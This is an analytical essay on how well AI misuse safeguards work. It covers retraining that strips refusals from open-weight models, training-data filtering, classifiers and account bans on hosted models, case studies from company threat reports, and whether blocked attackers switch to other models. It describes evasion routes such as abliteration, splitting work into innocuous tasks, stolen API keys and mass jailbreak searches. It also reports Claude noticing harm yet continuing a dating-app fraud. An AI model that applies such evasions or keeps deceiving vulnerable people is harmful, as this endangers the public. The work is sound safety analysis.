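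Hossain and colleagues reached a similar result applying seven published defences to each of three models. Four of the defences barely changed the average harmfulness score of the two instruction-trained models after malicious alteration. Two others severely damaged the Llama models' general ability, and attackers could still get harmful answers from them. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A version of TAR released by its inventors did somewhat better in the worst case, but scored about 18% on the test of general ability, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Few developers would publish a model that weak for such a small gain in safety.

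The defences were more useful against mild attacks. With careful tuning, one of them cut a model's harmfulness score after a deliberately weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help prevent accidents, because retraining a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service could unintentionally make it willing to explain how to make poisons. The defence does little against someone who is trying to remove the refusals, because they can use a stronger attack.

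The usual explanation for this record is that the weights still contain the knowledge that the model refuses to share, so an attacker only has to train the model to answer again, which takes far less training than teaching it the subject. Casper and colleagues think there may be fundamental limits to what training at this stage can make inaccessible. They write that an attacker with enough data and retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make this sufficiently onerous. They are unsure whether even that is possible, since thousands of retraining steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

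### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer could instead prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing material related to biological threats from a body of text and training language models from scratch on the rest. The work came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute.

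The researchers began with 24,453 scientific documents on relevant topics and had a language model extract a list of key terms. A program then searched the training text for those terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. The researchers could either remove all the remaining documents or pass them to a small classifier, trained on labelled examples to separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

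The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), some on filtered text and one on the full text. They compared the models on a public set of questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. They first had to repair the test, because choosing the longest answer got 46% of the multiple-choice questions right. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

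The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by retraining them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant throughout. By the team's measure, they withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best models with safeguards added after the main training. Retraining on harmless, unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not bring back the missing biology, presumably because the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

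A serious attacker could manage ten thousand steps of retraining. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 to rent at a few dollars per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands, but they expect attackers to be short of data. Building the public question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and that material is fairly harmless. An attacker would need dangerous text and people who can recognise it. Someone who can gather that text already has much of the knowledge the model lacks, so filtering seems likely to hinder an amateur far more than a state with its own weapons scientists.

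Filtering failed as a safeguard when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract that held the answer. This is a serious weakness now that many models can search the web. Adding circuit breaking strengthened the defence on these open-book questions, but an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text defeated every defence the team tried.

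O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model gives limited help in such cases, because a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model. This argument is less convincing for beginners, who might find the paper but not understand it. But the questions only tested whether a model could pick an answer out of a paragraph, which is much easier than planning a project from scattered sources. Human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, and a model without the background might have the same disadvantage as an outsider. Casper and colleagues know of no study that has tested this in large models.

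### OpenAI's worst-case test

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and rather weak, so they don't show what a determined attacker could do with a strong open-weight model. OpenAI investigated this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

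The refusals were easy to remove, and the altered model refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered model scored higher than experts, who got about 20%. It did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. On average, it still scored below OpenAI o3, a hosted model of the time.

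According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the version retrained for harm did not reach the level OpenAI calls High. In biology, that level means giving beginners meaningful help towards creating a known threat. OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, although it ran some of the biology tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit. The test is still better evidence than most developers provide. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it for harm before release.

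The reassuring part of the result came from the model's limited ability, because its refusals had failed completely. That protection does not last as open-weight models improve. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of a hosted model several months newer than o3, so the same test might well come out differently today. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the High level, and they call for better ways to prevent harmful retraining and for investment in society's defences.

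OpenAI had also filtered the training text of gpt-oss for hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. This appears to have achieved little, since the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. Filtering probably worked better in *Deep Ignorance* partly because it was more thorough. If a fact appears in 100 documents and a developer removes 50 of them, the model can still learn it from the rest. But OpenAI gave few details of its filter, so outsiders can't say exactly why it made so little difference.

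### Why biology differs from hacking

Filtering training data has not worked well for every kind of harm. When other teams removed toxic and generally harmful text, some of the resulting models were easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. A developer can keep a model from learning a precise scientific fact by removing the few documents that contain it, but rudeness or willingness to obey a harmful request depends on no particular fact and can emerge from almost any text.

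Kawin Ethayarajh, who works on applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that filtering might leave a model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious use. This objection is reasonable for a hosted model, whose defences include recognising suspicious requests. It matters less for an open-weight model, because an attacker can remove the refusals that depend on this recognition.

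Hacking is a difficult case for filtering because most of the skill is also useful for ordinary work. Finding a flaw in a program, like fixing a bug, requires reading code, following how data moves through it and testing what happens when something goes wrong. A filter could remove guides to breaking into networks, but a model good at programming might work out much of their content by itself. Removing enough code to prevent this would ruin the model for paying customers. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem.

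The hacking part of the gpt-oss test supports this. Training on 264 security puzzles improved the model only slightly, and the gain could have been due to chance. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. If hacking depends mostly on general ability, a developer that keeps improving its model for programmers will tend to improve it for attackers too.

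Refusals do not help much against hacking either. The released gpt-oss model never refused a task in OpenAI's hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. This is partly because the tests look like legitimate security exercises, but many real attacks do too when a user describes them carefully. For hacking, the critics' second premise is therefore close to true. A developer can make an open-weight model less helpful to careless or lazy attackers, but no known method withholds hacking skill from other attackers while keeping the model good at programming.

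The premise is weaker for biology, because some of the dangerous knowledge is in a limited body of specialist text and most customers would not miss it. The filter should probably not be too narrow, though. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole scientific domain gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic. This may be because a model can infer a small amount of missing knowledge from related material. But a wider filter also removes more useful knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* left virology out of its check on ordinary biology because it overlapped too much with the hazardous material, and a vaccine researcher would presumably find the filtered models less useful.

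No one has publicly shown that thorough filtering works on a model as large as GLM-5.3, or that it would stop a beginner in a laboratory as well as on a written test. A developer also has to commit to filtering early, and may learn only at the end of a long and expensive training run that the filter missed something. The developer may then have to start again. A rival that skips filtering can publish a model with the knowledge intact, and open-weight models that people have already downloaded will keep whatever biology they learned.

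## What safeguards on hosted models prevent

The critics' third premise is that people blocked by one model will use another. This matters only if hosted models block some misuse. Their developers have more ways to prevent it than the publisher of an open-weight model does.

### From sign-up to ban

Anyone who wants to misuse a hosted model first needs access to it. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and it can require proof of identity when an account seems to come from such a country or to belong to a reseller. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic says it bans accounts that fail this check, but it also describes many people who got past its access rules. Some bought access from resellers, who open accounts in bulk under false identities. Others stole API keys, the codes that connect a paying customer's software to the model, so their requests appeared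 to come from that customer.

Access rules seem to hold better when very few people have access. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed.

Once a user has an account, a classifier may screen each request before it reaches the model, as happens with Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that classifiers checked each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. The system either refused a flagged prompt or passed it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. For biology, the substitute is now Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Users can turn off automatic switching, and then a blocked request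 pauses the conversation until they edit it or send it to a weaker model themselves.

This hand-over prevents only the harm that the stronger model could have added, because a malicious user still gets whatever help the weaker one will give. The safeguard therefore matters most where the two models differ most. Anthropic says that Opus 5 cannot assist a malicious user in biology as much as Fable 5 could. Opus 5 may in turn pass some hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists writing exploits, penetration testing and searching compiled programs for flaws among them. Opus 5 will still search source code for vulnerabilities, which programmers need to do to secure their own software.

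If a request reaches the model, its training may lead it to refuse, and a second classifier may check any answer it gives. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian spyware developer. Its safeguards worked less well when the developer split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned of this weakness, and judging each request more accurately would not fix it.

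The remaining layer is the monitoring of accounts over time. The developer searches conversations for suspicious patterns, bans accounts and sometimes informs the authorities. It needs stored records to do this. Anthropic requires users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, whereas some earlier misusers had used services that stored nothing.

Monitoring often limits an attack after it has begun. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation while banning accounts, warning victims and working with the authorities. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful.

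### From evasion time to expected harm

The number of requests a developer blocks is a poor measure of how much misuse it prevents, because one person may try hundreds of times and succeed on the last. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes measuring how long it takes to evade the safeguards and then estimating how many attackers would give up before succeeding. The paper's safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit, is for a hypothetical developer.

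Experts write a set of requests that someone pursuing a particular kind of harm would need to make. Paid testers then try to get useful answers from the model with safeguards. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards, and plots the requests fulfilled against the time each tester spent.

Bans need to be tested separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts have little time to find other weaknesses. The testers therefore keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have lost one and adds the time it would take to get another. A second team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods, which the team cannot use.

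An uplift model then turns this time into expected harm. Suppose there are *a* attempts a year and each success does harm *D* on average. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance of success after spending time *t*, and let *f*(*t*) describe how attackers vary in the time they will spend. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* for a world without its assistant and for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the uplift. Safeguards reduce it by making attackers wait longer for the same chance of success. If an attacker can make *Q* requests a day without safeguards, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If evading the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days, the same requests take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days.

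As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten people a year attempt an attack. Anyone who finds the answers to 100 questions has a 5% chance of success, and anyone who gives up earlier fails.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 | 10% | 0.05 |

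The assistant adds 0.23 successes a year without safeguards and 0.03 with them, so the safeguards remove about 87% of the added risk. Anyone willing to spend 60 days still gets every answer, so a breakable safeguard can be quite useful as long as many attackers are impatient.

Estimates of attackers' patience rest on expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It covers novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt. It fits badly where someone can do serious harm with a few requests or within a few days, so it probably doesn't apply to a good deal of fraud. It also assumes that attackers ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards, so it doesn't account for an attacker who finds a cleverer way to divide the work.

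How much harm safeguards prevent also depends on which other models attackers can use. If an unguarded model would cut the work from 200 days to 25, attackers can already work faster with it than with the guarded assistant, so the assistant's safeguards prevent hardly any harm.

Evasion also gets easier after release, when far more people look for weaknesses and can share what they find. Clymer and colleagues would have the testers continue their work after release, partly by buying jailbreaks on the black market. If the estimated risk approached the limit, the developer would have a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the guarded model answer as if it had no safeguards, suddenly appeared. With their example numbers, risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still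 needed time to finish their projects. A one-month response would be fast enough in that case, but far too slow for an attack that takes three days.

### Measured effort

In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI compared how long its experts took to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. They needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second, roughly forty times as long. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

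Seven hours is not much for a state or a well-organised criminal group, but the people who did it in that time were specialists. A novice might need weeks or lose several accounts. If someone published the method, others could copy it in less time. The seven-hour figure also comes from biology, where developers have put some of their strongest safeguards, so it is a poor guide to how long a fraudster or hacker would need.

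A high refusal rate can be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic describes an AI developer that wanted Claude's reasoning to train another model. The developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal it. The vast majority failed, but the developer then used the few that had worked in a much larger campaign. An attacker looking for a jailbreak to get dangerous instructions can search in the same way if nobody bans the account first.

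### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Of these accounts, 560 (67.3%) had used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Most of the help therefore came while attackers were preparing, when a ban can still stop an attack before it reaches a victim. However, an attacker who already has working malware keeps it after losing the account. Refusals had also failed to prevent much of this work, since the accounts had done it before Anthropic closed them.

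Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. They added these parts instead of multiplying them so that working malware would still get a substantial score even if it had no known victim. A high score therefore means that an account deserves attention, but not that its attack is likely to succeed.

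The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues suggest that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated things, but they say better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue, so a change in which accounts left such detail could also have affected the percentages.

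The users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28. If the scores are roughly right, unskilled users can do worrying things with a model too. That makes safeguards against novices more valuable, because novices are presumably the least able to get around them. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has since introduced automatic blocks on its most capable models for requests such as ransomware development and mass data theft, but their figures do not show how well the blocks work.

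### Hacking and fraud cases

The individual cases in Anthropic's September report show more clearly what misuse the safeguards failed to stop. One group, whose activity Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security software detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until the software no longer did. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

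Criminals whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI agents to do nearly all the work of one theft. In about 34 hours they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies. A French-speaking activist working alone ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them connected with European politics, and built a site where anyone could look up the personal details of people affiliated with a political movement.

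Anthropic's safeguards failed to prevent these attacks. The company eventually banned all the users, which may have prevented further attacks, but they had already done considerable damage. Anthropic describes these cases as its most notable and novel, so they probably make the safeguards look worse than a random sample of misuse would.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos-class models. This is encouraging for its stronger safeguards but hard to interpret. The public has never had access to Mythos models, and Fable 5 was still new in June 2026, so attackers could try it for only part of the period from December 2025 to August 2026. Those who did try it may have gone undetected, or may have found that older models were good enough.

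The main fraud case involved a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. It told customers that all its members were human, but Claude operated about three-quarters of the profiles they saw. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 of these fake profiles exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio also paid gig workers to make video calls and follow customers on social media to make the apps seem genuine.

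Refusal training did almost nothing to stop this fraud. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-playing app, and nothing in a single conversation showed that the customer was paying under false pretences. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, it identified the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a customer mentioned a serious illness, but continued anyway. Anthropic had to look at the whole operation to recognise the fraud, including how it reached Claude through resellers and hid features from app stores. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context and their view that a hosted model gives investigators an advantage.

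### Biology cases

Safeguards did more in biology. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic found that the classifier had blocked every related exchange. The request came through a platform that gave virologists covert access to US models. Anthropic banned the operator's accounts, but the operator returned within days. The research also continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

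Another researcher, working on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All of them were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design, and that its stronger models would have given substantially more. This is probably the report's best example of a safeguard limiting the help a user gets without stopping them altogether. However, the estimate is Anthropic's own, and nobody has tested it by giving a similar researcher a stronger model.

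The classifiers did not stop a third project. A customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. That knowledge could help weaken a virus or make one more dangerous, and the application's stated goal was to weaken one. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes, and the classifier let nearly all of this through.

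Anthropic says this was intentional, because the classifier exists mainly to keep novices from learning how to make known biological weapons. A classifier that also blocked new research on toxins would block work on painkillers. The company does not claim that any of the five researchers meant harm. It concludes that a classifier alone cannot separate good purposes from bad ones in such work, and that the safest way to offer advanced biological capabilities is to limit them to approved users whose institutions the company can check.

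In the report, a classifier that looks for a narrow set of dangerous subjects seems to have kept people from getting the strongest help on those subjects. It could not keep them from getting such help with research whose purpose was unclear, or with deceptions whose individual messages looked innocent.

### What company reports cannot show

Other developers publish similar accounts. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that most attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster. Google described people who posed as students in hacking competitions to get help from its Gemini models, and malware that queried a language model while running. Anthropic writes more dramatically of a collapse in the gap between states and individuals, but it also says that the attacks are familiar and that AI has mainly reduced the labour they require.

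These companies cannot count misuse they fail to notice, and they may need outside help to notice it. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from independent investigators, and political manipulation in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. If a company reports twice as many cases as the year before, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become better at finding it. Similarly, a company that reports more cases than another may have better investigators.

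The companies also choose which cases to publish. WDBO, a US broadcaster, noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its September report. A company in that position may want investors to see that its models are powerful and its security team is alert. Still, the report includes some embarrassing failures, such as Claude continuing to deceive people in distress. Outside work also supports a few of the details. Microsoft, for example, had published its own account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to the Russian group.

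A more basic difficulty is that there is no comparison group. Anthropic closed the account of a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. Few real readers paid attention to them. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience. That may be right, but many influence campaigns never find an audience. To measure what the ban prevented, we would need to know how similar campaigns did when nobody interfered.

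Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing similar users before and after a developer introduces a new classifier, or on models with different safeguards. They would also have to track what blocked users did afterwards, which a developer usually cannot see once people leave its service. So far, the threat reports show that hosted safeguards block some requests and end some operations, but they do not give a value for *b*, the share of attempted misuse that the safeguards block.

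### The cost to legitimate users

Safeguards also block people who mean no harm, and security workers are especially likely to encounter this problem. When Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, investigated a breach of its own systems in July 2026, hosted models refused to help its defenders, so they got help from an open-weight model instead. A record of an attack contains the same commands and malicious code as the attack itself, so a classifier that sees only the text may be unable to distinguish a defender from an attacker.

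The design of the checks makes this worse, because Anthropic says that its classifiers review everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something the user never typed can trigger a hand-over. Hacking also seems harder to classify than biology, judging by Anthropic's billing rules. The company charges for some blocked requests about biology, distillation and AI development, because its false alarms are rarest there. It does not charge for hacking requests that it blocks before any answer, presumably because more of them are legitimate.

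The measures that make misuse easier to detect also make it harder for outsiders to check how capable Fable 5 is. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would have stored them for 30 days.

Developers have responded by giving vetted users more freedom. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which Guru and colleagues describe, lets approved defenders use Anthropic's models for work that attackers also do. Anthropic proposes the same approach for advanced biology. Vetting can reduce false alarms because the developer knows who is asking as well as what they ask. It is less useful to someone who discovers a break-in at night and has not yet applied, or to a small foreign team that does not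 meet the developer's conditions.

Vetted access also gives attackers a new target. Anthropic reports that some groups already try to reach restricted models through evaluators, AI vendors and trusted-access programmes. A key stolen from an approved security company could be much more useful to an attacker than an ordinary customer's, because it may allow requests that the safeguards would otherwise block. Developers will probably have to keep monitoring approved users, even though those users applied partly to avoid interruptions.

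## Whether blocked attackers switch to unguarded models

Some blocked users clearly switch to another model or method. Hugging Face's investigators turned to an open-weight model when hosted ones refused to help, and Anthropic says Z.ai's researchers dropped Fable for a rival's model. The critics' third premise is that attackers do the same, so refusing them prevents nothing. How much switching weakens safeguards depends on how many people switch and how much worse their new tool is.

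### Counting what a block prevents

Suppose attackers make *N* attempts at some crime with a guarded model, and its safeguards block a share *b* of them. Let *s* be the share of blocked attempts that move to the best unguarded model, whether or not they then succeed. The other blocked attackers go ahead without a model. Attempts succeed at a rate *g* with the guarded model when it does not block them, *u* with the unguarded model and *z* with no model. The number of successful attacks that the safeguards avert is

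*N* × *b* × [(1 − *s*)(*g* − *z*) + *s*(*g* − *u*)]

Attackers who carry on without a model lose all the help it would have given them, *g* − *z*. Those who switch lose only the difference in help between the two models, *g* − *u*. In the critics' argument, everyone switches (*s* = 1) to an equally good model (*u* = *g*), so the result is zero.

This invented example uses 1,000 attempts, with *b* = 0.8, *s* = 0.6, *g* = 10%, *u* = 6% and *z* = 2%. Without safeguards, 100 attacks would succeed. With them, the 200 attempts that get through produce 20 successes, the 480 that switch produce about 29, and the 320 that go ahead without a model produce about 6. The total is about 55, so the safeguards prevent about 45 successful attacks. If *u* rises to 10%, matching the guarded model, the attempts that switch produce 48 successes and the safeguards prevent only about 26.

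The same formula gives the share of the safeguards' benefit that switching cancels: *s* × (*u* − *z*)/(*g* − *z*). In the example, that share is 30%. When the unguarded model catches up, the share equals *s*, which is 60% here. Open-weight models are only about four months behind in hacking, so the argument depends more and more on how many people switch.

### Displacement in other crimes

Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades because critics of locks, cameras and police patrols object that burglars will just go elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit. The evaluators checked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of those checks, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.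 In 27% they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", where crime also fell in places or at times that the measure did not cover.

The 0.26 figure is the share of checks that found any displacement. A check could find it whether 5% or 90% of the offenders had moved, so the figure can't be used as the value of *s*. Thirteen of the studies provide better evidence because they allowed the sizes of the changes to be compared. When crime moved to nearby places in these studies, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

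Later reviews mostly agree that displacement is incomplete but differ on how common it is. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, which covers studies published up to March 2021, found signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies. That share may be high partly because a study counts if any one of its checks found displacement. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, by Telep, Weisburd and colleagues, examined 43 studies of larger areas and concluded that displacement was uncommon there too. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024), an overview of 17 systematic reviews, found that measures aimed at particular places do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas.

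Some blocked offenders don't switch to another target or method because they were only taking an easy opportunity. Others know one neighbourhood or one method and would have to learn another. When New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell and evaluators saw no shift to other robberies. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects career criminals to look for alternatives more often than casual offenders do, especially when they want money.

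Software removes several of these obstacles. A burglar who changes neighbourhood has to learn new streets and escape routes, while a blocked user can put the same request to another model within a minute. Criminologists call this change of method tactical displacement, and they have studied it much less than movement between places. Only 49 of the 572 checks looked for it. The Center also warns that evaluators may miss offenders who move to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. The burglary studies therefore probably give too low a value of *s* for language models.

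### Attacks for hire

A closer comparison is with booters, websites that flood a victim's server with traffic for a fee. Like a chatbot, a booter lets someone with little skill do something technical, and a customer who loses one can look for another online. In December 2018 the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 of them. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of the seized services was back among the million most popular websites within three days, at an address its operator had registered six months earlier, apparently to prepare for a seizure.

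*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reports that earlier actions of this kind considerably reduced booter activity, but often only briefly, with customers moving to other booters. On cybercrime forums, some users said they had moved to another site, while others said they had stopped or changed their practices. British police had more success with advertisements warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. A few thousand pounds of advertising stopped the growth in attacks on British targets for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended.

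This suggests that committed customers switch readily and that many casual ones can easily be put off, at least for a while. Refusals may prevent less switching than seizures do, because a seizure removes a supplier and a refusal leaves every other supplier in business. But a booter customer only has to find another website, while someone who wants a capable unguarded model may also need hardware to run it.

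### Which models attackers use

Attackers have gone to a lot of trouble to use hosted models when free unguarded ones were available. In the cases Anthropic described in September 2026, they stole customers' keys or bought access from resellers to reach Claude. Presumably they found it more capable or more convenient than a model they could run themselves. But Anthropic's reports leave out anyone who gave up on Claude and switched to a model on their own machine, so we can't estimate *s* from them.

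Some evidence from outside the companies comes from Antonia Juelich's 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction, which Ingram reports in *The handler was the app*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* says that the former fighters had used major frontier systems for military purposes. The groups seem to have used American companies' chatbots despite having strong reasons to avoid those companies.

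One explanation is that the chatbots often answered. The same article reports that on 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, said that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its staff asked. Attackers have no reason to switch from a model that does not block them. The problem in this case is a low *b*, and better safeguards could still help.

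*Guardrails Under Test* describes a wider test by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit. Its staff graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. They asked each question once, without a jailbreak. Around a third of the answers gave help beyond what an ordinary search would return. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about subjects such as operational security (avoiding detection). Developers seem to have put safeguards on the subjects they expected people to ask about.

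In a later round of tests on more than 130 models, three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject. Open-weight models with their safeguards intact scored about as well as hosted ones. A user blocked by one model may therefore get an answer from another mainstream model, without needing an altered one.

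Evidence that attackers use altered models is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report, describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bombing. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's guardrails, and another user recommended a tool that removes them. The forum exchange matches the critics' description of switching almost exactly, but one exchange does not show how often switching happens or whether the scammer followed the advice.

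CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorists using the models in its study, apart from one extremist chatbot. This is weak reassurance, because developers receive no records from models that run on people's own computers. The organisation has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools.

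Terrorism researchers disagree about whether attackers will come to prefer altered models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists have historically favoured cheap, reliable technology over sophisticated innovation, and that evidence of AI greatly improving their operations is limited. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because an altered model on private hardware is cheap and adaptable, and needs no account that a company could monitor or close. A hosted chatbot on a phone is probably even simpler at present, but every ban or arrest based on chat records gives attackers another reason to run their own models.

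People seek out unguarded services when these are easy to use. The non-profit AI Forensics set up a decoy image-editing tool on Hugging Face that collected requests without producing any images. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the tool received 1,081 requests in a week, 73% of them sexual, although no one had advertised it for that purpose. These requests were for images, and the users may never have tried a guarded service first. Still, they needed only a web browser, and a company that offered an unguarded language model in the same way could attract many people who would never download one.

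### The supply of altered models

Hugging Face lists over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. Abliteration is a common way of altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing. Counts that include more kinds of model are higher. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper says that anyone who searches Hugging Face with the right keywords can find 15,000 uncensored models. Tech Against Terrorism puts the number of repositories that advertise models as uncensored or without safeguards at more than 29,000, according to CBS News.

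The growth matters more than the exact number. An attacker who switches needs only one good altered model, and many of the thousands are presumably variants of the same few. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of abliterated versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss have appeared since its release. These counts measure uploads and are weak evidence of how many people use the models or for what purpose. Security researchers and writers of adult fiction also want models that don't refuse.

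Some attackers may not need their own hardware. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying open-weight models on computers that anyone could reach over the internet, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. They warned that hackers could take over these computers and use the models for spam or phishing. They also found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed a model's guardrails.

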